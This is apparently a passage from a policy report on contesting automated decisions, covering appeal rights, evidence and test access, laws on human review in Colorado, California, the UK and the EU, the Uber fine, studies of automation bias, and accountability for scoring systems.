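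People with time, education or money are also more likely to appeal, so the right can widen the inequality it was meant to reduce. The Chicago Tribune's *The Tax Divide* (2017) found this in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor used computer models to value homes for property tax. The valuations already favoured the owners of expensive homes, and appeals made this worse because owners in wealthier areas appealed more often. Organisations can lower the barriers. The August draft in Colorado would require a direct link in the refusal letter and forbid fees for identity checks. Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers who help people find their grounds, which would be more useful to those who struggle with forms but cost much more.

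The most serious objection is that a successful appeal usually changes one decision and leaves the system as it was, as happened under Robodebt. Kaminski and Urban observe that American proposals have mostly favoured system-wide duties, such as audits and impact assessments, over individual rights. But the two can support each other, because appeals can reveal faults that an audit missed. For this to work, the organisation must look for other people with the same problem whenever someone wins an appeal. Colorado's August draft lets a reviewer have a faulty system corrected but doesn't require the organisation to reopen its earlier refusals. If one applicant proves that a teacher forgot to mark the register, the university should check the scores of everyone else in that class, including those who never complained.

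## What a person needs to show that a decision was wrong

An applicant can fully understand a refusal and still be unable to show that it is wrong. Suppose the scholarship letter gives only the score, 66.4, and the attendance figure that would have been enough, 68. Because of a clerical error, the applicant's attendance was recorded as 50 when it was really 70. With the true figure, the score is 36 + 20.4 + 14 = 70.4, and the applicant gets the money. The letter correctly describes what the program did with the 50, but it doesn't reveal the error, and perhaps nobody at the university knows about it.

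An applicant who remembers attending about 70 per cent of classes may notice the mistake, but only because the letter happened to mention attendance. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about the ratio would expose the error, but such errors tend to be random, so the bank can't know which counterfactual to send.

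Stewart calls this problem "explanation without evidence", one of five points at which a challenge can fail. People may get no reason, be unable to check the reason, have nobody to hear them, face a reviewer who follows no standards, or win without getting a remedy. Laws on explanation mostly deal with missing reasons. To check a reason, people may need to verify the data and the calculation, compare their treatment with that of similar people, or test how the system responds to different inputs. The scholarship applicant mainly needs verification, so they must see the 50 and have a school report that says 70.

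### Two senses of "wrong"

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines two kinds of wrong decision. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent. A refusal is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe at the time. It is "epistemically" incorrect if the applicant's true details put the chance above 50 per cent, but the bank had false details or its model estimated the chance badly.

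Under both definitions, the standard is the bank's own aims, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the lending policy is unfair. This is useful because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that wants reliable borrowers has a reason to correct such mistakes. But that reason may be weak if reviewing refusals costs more than the bank would earn from a few extra good customers.

### Why an odd explanation proves little

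People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Using LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case, they confirmed that a larger request counted in the applicant's favour.

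If a model refuses a loan but accepts a request for a larger one, it is wrong about at least one of the two requests. This does not show that the applicant should have got the loan, because the mistake may be accepting the larger request. Suppose one applicant has a 20 per cent chance of repaying and a very similar applicant has a 26 per cent chance. If the model refuses the first and accepts the second, its mistake is accepting the second, who is also unlikely to repay.

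The paper proves similar limits for LIME and Anchors, a method that searches for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's answer. Even if the person's common sense is right, a conflict between it and either method's explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models make such errors. The tree in the example did, because the researchers let it grow without limit. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, slightly worse than lending to everybody, since 70 per cent of the applicants in the data were good risks.

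This argument is sound, but it is about what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and a refusal that becomes an acceptance when the applicant asks for more money surely meets that standard.

Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful for showing discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may by itself be sufficient grounds for demanding a review. In other cases, the person has to show more. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs, could have used a counterfactual about his personality test results. But he would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered those results and had no bearing on the work.

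An organisation is unlikely to volunteer counterfactuals of this kind. It will normally mention things people can change, such as attendance, rather than race or age. Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because a model's decisions might show no bias by race or sex alone and still favour white men. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test.

Counterfactuals are less useful when a model is reliable in general but wrong about an unusual person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often gives patients too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

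### Corrected facts and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues propose evidence that bears on the decision itself. The simplest is a wrong entry in the person's record. If the applicant proves that their attendance figure is 70, and the program awards a scholarship at 70, the university can defend the refusal only by doubting its own program. The applicant can work out the result by hand if the program uses a simple formula, but with a learned model they would need what the paper calls "what-if" access, which lets people submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results.

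A decision can also leave out something important, such as the illness behind a low attendance figure. The paper proves that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its mistakes, on average. This supports letting people submit new evidence, but it doesn't establish how much a hospital stay should count, so the applicant has to argue that with a person at the university.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

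The last kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Suppose the university trains a model to predict which applicants will finish their degrees, and training produces the same weights as before, 0.5 for grades, 0.3 for the test and 0.2 for attendance. A second model, just as accurate on past students, ignores attendance and gives grades a weight of 0.7 and the test 0.3. With the false attendance figure of 50 still on file, the first model scores the applicant at 66.4 and the second at 50.4 + 20.4 = 70.8, so the result depends on which model the university installed. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person in this position may have grounds to question whether the decision was objective.

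Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people how much a random set of equally good models disagrees about their case. Suppose 60 out of 100 models would refuse the applicant a scholarship and 40 would award it. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong, and otherwise 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. That doesn't mean this refusal has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, because all 60 refusing models may be right. Disagreement this large is a good reason for a person to read the file, but a corrected register is a much better reason than disagreement to award the scholarship.

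How often models disagree depends on the task. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built alternatives to a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Two models drawn at random from a set of 78 agreed about a released prisoner 91 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about people near the threshold. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found far more disagreement at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different years of admissions data, and the models put 73.2 per cent of 19,545 applicants in different score bands. The difference between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because the prison models had two possible outputs and the admissions models had ten, and nearly half of the admissions disagreements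 were by a single band.

Lee and colleagues also randomly chose which of the two scores admissions officers saw. When an applicant's two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement between models may matter less when officers treat the score as one factor among many. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, about a fifth of the university's 5.4 per cent admission rate.

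Singh and Castillo would resolve the doubt without waiting for a challenge, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. For people released in 2019, this "built-in appeal" wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for the researchers' basic models, but it also missed 31 per cent of those who did, up from 17 per cent. A university could give applicants the benefit of the doubt in the same way, but every extra award would cost money.

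### What European law gives access to

Freiesleben and colleagues say people "arguably" have a right to all this evidence under the GDPR. For solely automated decisions, people have the right to express their point of view under Article 22(3), which could include submitting overlooked facts. The right to an explanation could cover what-if access and the disagreement between models. Under the non-binding Recital 71, organisations should use suitable statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

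The argument is strongest for wrong data, because Article 15 already entitles applicants to a copy of the data about them, including the 50. It is weaker for what-if access, because the counterfactuals that the EU Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* don't clearly let people choose which data to change. The ruling gives even less support for a right to learn about other models, because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". The university never applied the other 99 models and may never have trained them.

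### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart examined 168 disputes over automated decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields such as employment, housing and criminal justice. Challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without access succeeded in one of 11. Success included settlements of at least $50,000. Among challengers with access, the success rate was 94 per cent both when the organisation had explained the decision in detail and when it had not explained it at all.

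The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US federal agency, won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup because it could compare results across applicants and show that the company's software filtered out people over 55. One applicant's rejection letter would probably not have revealed this. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not find out how the risk tool COMPAS weighted its inputs, although a Wisconsin court took his COMPAS score into account when sentencing him. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

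These success rates don't show that access to evidence would help a typical applicant as much. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart acknowledges this and uses the figures only to show where challenges fail. One person did all the coding, and it is inconsistent. The text says that challengers in disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn had access to evidence but lost because the data were ambiguous, the sample was too small or the company had a legitimate explanation. The case list records all three as having no access.

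Evidence also doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. Stewart's examples are six failed lawsuits against online platforms. The study attributes the failures to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The point is right, but the examples are poor. The study oddly records *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook* as cases with full access, although courts dismissed both before the parties had exchanged evidence.

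### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting the affected person choose the counterfactuals. Within 30 days of a refusal, the person could ask to use a test version of the system, submit up to 50 altered applications, and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and the percentile rank for each. The organisation would have to run the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's invented example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference, though it doesn't get her the job.

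Huang and Grote also recommend letting the person run repeated queries of their own choosing. These queries wouldn't show the scholarship applicant that the 50 is false, but they would show that correcting it changes the result.

Organisations may object that the answers would reveal trade secrets. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. That may protect a large model, but not a formula as simple as the scholarship's. For sensitive systems such as fraud detection, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives examine the system for the person, or that a neutral third party verify its behaviour in confidence. Using such intermediaries seems the best answer where a secret is genuine, and it could work for simple commercial formulas too. But someone has to pay them, and the applicant has to accept a finding they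 can't check.

A neutral reviewer could also help protect privacy, because comparing an applicant with real people means looking at those people's files. Made-up test applications avoid this, but Huang and Grote warn that the answers to repeated queries may still let someone infer sensitive information or reconstruct the model. Limiting queries reduces this risk, but also the chance of finding the error. Stewart suggests publishing error rates by group as well, which would protect individual files but couldn't show whether a particular refusal was right.

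On gaming, Stewart points to American fair housing tests, in which matched pairs of testers have posed as applicants since 1968 without the abuse people predicted. The comparison is loose, because a tester who catches a landlord discriminating doesn't learn how to get a flat, whereas an applicant with 50 queries might learn how to raise a score. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

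The cost of testing is uncertain. Stewart expects it to add less than a tenth to the cost of deploying a system, partly because American consumers file only about 8 million credit report disputes a year, at $5 to $10 each. But running 50 tests on an archived model may cost more than checking one credit record. Freiesleben and colleagues' proposals could also require organisations to train extra models, but they reply that an organisation perhaps shouldn't automate a decision if it can't support a challenge to it. A small college could answer that without automation, an officer would make the decision, and nobody could test the officer's reasoning.

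### Records and the burden of proof

Much of this evidence will exist only if the organisation keeps it. Stewart would require organisations to keep logs for three years. If the university had deleted the model that refused the applicant, the reviewer would presume in the applicant's favour. A suspicious test result would also shift the burden to the organisation, which would have to give a legitimate reason for it. Singh and Castillo note that EU law instead requires people who claim discrimination to produce the first evidence themselves, which is difficult if they can't see the scoring rule.

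Shifting the burden of proof to the organisation is easy to defend when it has lost or deleted its records. Test results need more care, because nearly every learned model gives strange results for some input. Stewart would allow an appeal if a change that should not matter moved someone by more than 15 percentile points, but admits that this figure relies on an estimate of ordinary noise from informal tests. Regulators would have to measure the noise in each kind of system before setting a fair limit.

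In a comment on Colorado's interim draft rules, filed on 24 October 2026, Kerry Thornhill proposes less than a right to test the system. According to the summary on Contestability, organisations would have to give reasons specific to the decision and separate the factors behind the software's output from their own reasons for acting on it. People would get the supporting information in time to use it and would be protected from avoidable harm while the review is pending. Organisations would also have to record at the time what the human decision-maker considered. The department has not adopted these proposals. Under them, the scholarship letter would have to name the attendance figure of 50 as a reason for the refusal, and the university's records would show whether the officer who upheld it had opened the register.

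## What makes human review real

A human reviewer helps the scholarship applicant only by examining how the score was produced. An officer who confirms the refusal because 66.4 is below 70 has merely compared two numbers. Legislators have therefore tried to define what a person must do for their involvement to count as human review, and researchers have tested how well people do it.

### Deciding, supervising and reviewing

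Suppose a scholarship officer reads each file with the score beside it and makes the decision. A manager watches the program's results over the year and can switch it off if it starts refusing everyone from one school. A reviewer hears complaints from applicants, such as one whose teacher forgot to mark the register.

The officer needs the whole file before the letter goes out, the manager needs totals and may never open a file, and the reviewer needs the register. A good reviewer doesn't make up for a missing officer. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank whose system sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO still treats the original decision as solely automated.

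### Four sets of criteria

The table compares Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review", California's test of human involvement, the British draft, and the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight (Article 14, and Article 26 for deployers).

| | Colorado | California | UK draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose job | Reviewer | Officer | Officer | Mainly the manager, but also anyone who uses the output |
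| Authority | Approve, modify or override the decision | Make or change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system |
| Evidence | "Relevant, available primary evidence" | The output and any other relevant information | The data and factors behind the decision | No specific evidence |
| Knowledge | Training in review; enough information about the output | How to interpret and use the output | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits |
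| Deference | Must not "default to the system output" | No separate rule | Involvement must be active, not a token gesture | Must be able to remain aware of over-reliance |

The differences in the evidence row matter most to the applicant. The Colorado General Assembly didn't define "primary evidence", but the term most naturally means the register itself or a report from the school, rather than the figure the program received. A Californian officer could weigh the 66.4 against the references without questioning the attendance figure of 50. A British officer would have to take the 50 into account, but the draft doesn't clearly require anyone to ask where it came from.

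Colorado also requires that the reviewer be able to find out the output's intended use, main limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors. The developer can keep the source code and weights secret. The information available to the reviewer is enough to check a register, but probably not whether the program calculated the score correctly.

The ban on defaulting to the output is sensible but hard to enforce, because the result is the same whether a reviewer agrees with the program after an hour's thought or after a glance. None of the four definitions requires the reviewer to be someone other than the officer who made the decision.

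The British draft is the strictest about timing. The officer must be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it, and must meet the criteria in every case. Spot checks don't count, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It is also not enough for a person to have designed the system or typed in the data. The organisation should keep a record of what the officer did.

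Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a design rule. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes helping those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, although people can be aware of this tendency and still fail to resist it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems listed in Annex III, neither article applies until 2 December 2027.

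The British criteria aren't final. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also prepare a separate code of practice, which will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

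### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for leaving humans out of decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 if it suspected them of fraud or if their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it permanently deactivated their accounts, so they could no longer earn money through Uber.

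The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, Reuters reported (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Software can detect a detour, for example, but may misread it. The GPS record will show that the driver took the longer road, but it may not show that the passenger asked for it or that the police had closed the shorter one.

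The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines in the same case: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

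In its third decision, dated 17 August, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions for suspected fraud and in the temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber had therefore broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions. It had also breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automation.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reported that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by software alone, which implies that it once did. The difference may be the reporter's paraphrase, but the appeal may well depend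 on this point.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers one year out of several and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has published no total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders can't calculate a fair ratio. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, which explains why it is so large even if few drivers lost their accounts.

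The argument that suspensions were brief supports reducing the fine more than overturning it. A week without income can badly hurt a driver with rent to pay, and successfully appealing a suspension afterwards doesn't bring back the missed rides. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

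If the authority has the facts right, there was no human review in this case, so it didn't have to judge the quality of one. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that harder question in April 2023, in a case brought by other drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had examined those cases. The court held that their involvement was little more than symbolic and that Uber had not shown their qualifications.

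### Dismissal and discipline in California

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026) will prohibit employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss employees. If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

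An employer who relied primarily on the system for a decision must send a separate written notice with it. The notice must disclose this reliance, state that a human corroborated the output, name a contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. On request, the employee gets a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The Act does not provide a right to appeal.

The Act's main weakness is what it counts as corroboration. The human reviewer may use manager evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may also use the data that produced the output. Suppose a faulty clock records a warehouse worker as late twelve times, and the system recommends dismissal. A reviewer who checks the clock's records will find twelve late arrivals and can say the data support the recommendation. A supervisor who saw the worker arrive on time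 would expose the mistake, but the Act doesn't require the reviewer to ask a supervisor. It also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. In June it still required an independent investigation by a human reviewer, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue, replaced a copy of twelve months of data with a description, and took "deactivation" out of the main duties. The final Act covers employees, and California generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors, so it would probably not protect a Californian driver in the position of the French ones.

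The word "deactivation" remains in the clause on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That condition doesn't mention dismissals. A court would probably include them, because the same sentence later refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision", but an employer's lawyer will surely raise the omission.

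The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is unlikely to worry a large employer. They can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal costs. Employers and unions can agree to waive the Act if their collective agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

### Whether people recognise a wrong output

The case for human review assumes that reviewers recognise wrong outputs and act on them, and that their employer lets them do so. If any of these assumptions is false, the organisation pays for reviews that don't correct errors.

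The best evidence that people can recognise a program's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scored the risk to each child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong without anyone knowing. Call workers followed the program's recommendations less often when the score was wrong than when it was right, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of them. The workers had information that the program lacked, including what the caller had told them.

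Experiments with planted errors are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly, and inexperienced ones 80 per cent. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists classified only 46 per cent correctly, and the inexperienced ones 20 per cent.

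Reviewers may miss a system's mistakes even when their employer has met a training requirement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked on six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The comparison is with doctors who got sound advice, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without it.

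Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reading files isn't a visual search, so the exact rates won't apply. But if the same tendency holds, the scholarship officer will become worse at catching the program's errors as the program improves.

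### Whether they act on it

People sometimes follow advice they don't value. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Participants given no advice or racially neutral advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Under some conditions, this happened even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

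Disagreeing with an automated system takes more effort than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct each error they reported, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Scholarship offices often create the same incentive unintentionally, for instance by letting an officer confirm a refusal with one click but requiring a written justification for an award.

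Not every study finds that people defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In Lee and colleagues' American admissions experiment, showing officers the higher of two scores made no detectable difference to admissions.

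Differences between the tasks seem to explain much of this disagreement. The admissions officers had a full file and treated the score as a small part of it, whereas Wilson's participants had short résumés and little other information. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with a system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people alone were better than the system, the combination did better than either. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information that the program lacks, such as what happened to the attendance register.

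### Whether the employer lets them

Employers can prevent human review without forbidding it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, listed lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons. This arrangement would have complied with a law that required only that clerks have the authority to change the result.

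For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests above fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

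This premise is the easiest to fix, because employers control it directly. They can give officers enough time, make agreeing and disagreeing with the system take equal effort, and stop requiring explanations only from officers who override it. Regulators can also check these working conditions more easily than they can check what an officer was thinking.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks legislators rely on human oversight far too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by automated systems, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this.

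Green also argues that such policies can do harm. A government can defend a faulty system by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong it can blame that human, who had little real control. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that experiments support the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then examine the agency's justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system.

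Some scholars accept most of the evidence but would still keep human reviewers. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, for example by limiting their terms and having several people decide together. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that besides correcting errors, humans may be there to give reasons, treat people with dignity or take responsibility, and that someone who is bad at catching errors may do some of these well. Legislators should therefore decide what purpose the human serves and design the job for it.

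Green is right about officers who see a score when they decide, and probably about managers too, but the critique is weaker against review after a complaint. Nearly all the experiments test people who see a machine's advice and have no particular reason to doubt it, whereas a reviewer gets a specific objection and often new evidence, such as the school's report. The success rates of appeals to American health insurers suggest that such reviews do change results. Those rates don't show that the reversals were right, but they would be unlikely if reviewers simply deferred.

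### Detecting a rubber stamp

Organisations' own accounts of their reviews aren't reliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. But Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that when the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment, it concluded that many were probably taking solely automated decisions. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the ICO found the human review these employers claimed was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied.

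An obvious measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate near zero, as in the Polish job centres, is a warning sign, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the scholarship program is wrong in 30 files out of 1,000, and the officer overrides it in 30. The officer may have corrected every error, or changed 30 correct results and missed every error. Overrides can also be unfair. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

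Time per case can show that no real review took place. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a program to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the program was for simple, low-cost tests and sped up payment, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, even for a low-cost test. A long average time is weaker evidence that real review did take place, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

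Planted errors test the reviewer's judgement directly. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and the British regulator's audit toolkit for AI suggests "mystery shopping" with misleading data that a reviewer should reject. The university could mix 20 applications with deliberately wrong scores into an officer's pile. The applicants should be invented, so that no real person loses a scholarship to the test. An officer who caught six of the errors would have caught 30 per cent, but with so few files the officer's true rate could be from about 12 to 54 per cent. The university would need more files, or results pooled over several officers, before drawing conclusions about anyone.

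These measures are of little use to a regulator unless the organisation keeps the data. Colorado's Act will require organisations to keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. The Act's examples include version numbers and change logs, but not overrides or review times.

European data protection regulators plan a joint action on recruitment in 2027. In earlier joint actions, national authorities sent organisations similar questionnaires or opened investigations, then published their findings together. If they do the same in 2027, they could usefully ask employers for override rates and review times as well as written policies, since almost any employer can produce a policy that promises meaningful review.

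### What review costs

Businesses object that reviewing every decision removes the savings that led them to automate. Suppose the university refuses 8,000 of 10,000 applicants. If an officer spends six minutes reviewing each refusal, the work takes 800 hours a year. If the university instead reviews a refusal only when the applicant complains, and one refused applicant in 200 does, the officer can spend a full hour on each of the 40 cases, or 40 hours a year.

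Under the cheaper arrangement, the other 7,960 applicants get no review, including those who never noticed an error in their record. In Britain, the decisions also count as solely automated, so all the safeguards for such decisions apply. A university can reasonably choose this arrangement, provided that it says so and doesn't describe the program as merely an aid to its officers.

Delay is a better objection in some cases. A platform that suspects a driver of fraud may lose money, or put passengers at risk, while it waits for a reviewer. It could suspend the account at once and require a person to review the case within hours, which would limit the harm to an innocent driver. Under the British draft, a significant suspension would still count as automated because nobody reviewed it before it took effect.

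Employers also complain about rules that reach harmless software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader predecessor of SB 947, in October 2025, partly because it would have required businesses to give notice even when they used innocuous tools. SB 947 avoids most of that burden by covering only discipline and dismissal, where employers already keep personnel files and usually talk to a manager. Having one more person check the facts, such as whether the clock was working, is a small expense when the decision ends someone's job.

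## Accountability of the organisations that build and use the systems

Someone has to be accountable for the program as a whole. A reviewer who opens the attendance register can correct one applicant's score, but may never notice that the program refuses one group of applicants far more often than another, because no single file shows the difference.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

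One can test an accountability arrangement by asking who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Uber had to answer to the Dutch data protection authority for automatic suspensions, and the authority fined it. Under Robodebt, the department answered to the appeals tribunal for only one debt at a time.

Transparency alone doesn't make an organisation accountable for the systems it uses. New York City's law on bias audits, for example, requires employers to publish figures on bias in their hiring software, but it doesn't require them to change the software, even if the figures show that it strongly favours one group.

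Accountability differs from legal liability, which means that a court or regulator can make an organisation pay for breaking a legal rule. For example, a university's governing board can demand an explanation for a lawful but foolish scoring formula and remove the person who chose it. A company can also be liable without being accountable, for instance if it settles a lawsuit and never explains what its software did.

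### Patterns that no applicant can see

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for the scholarship, and 30 from group A and 50 from group B succeed. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group A's is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60.

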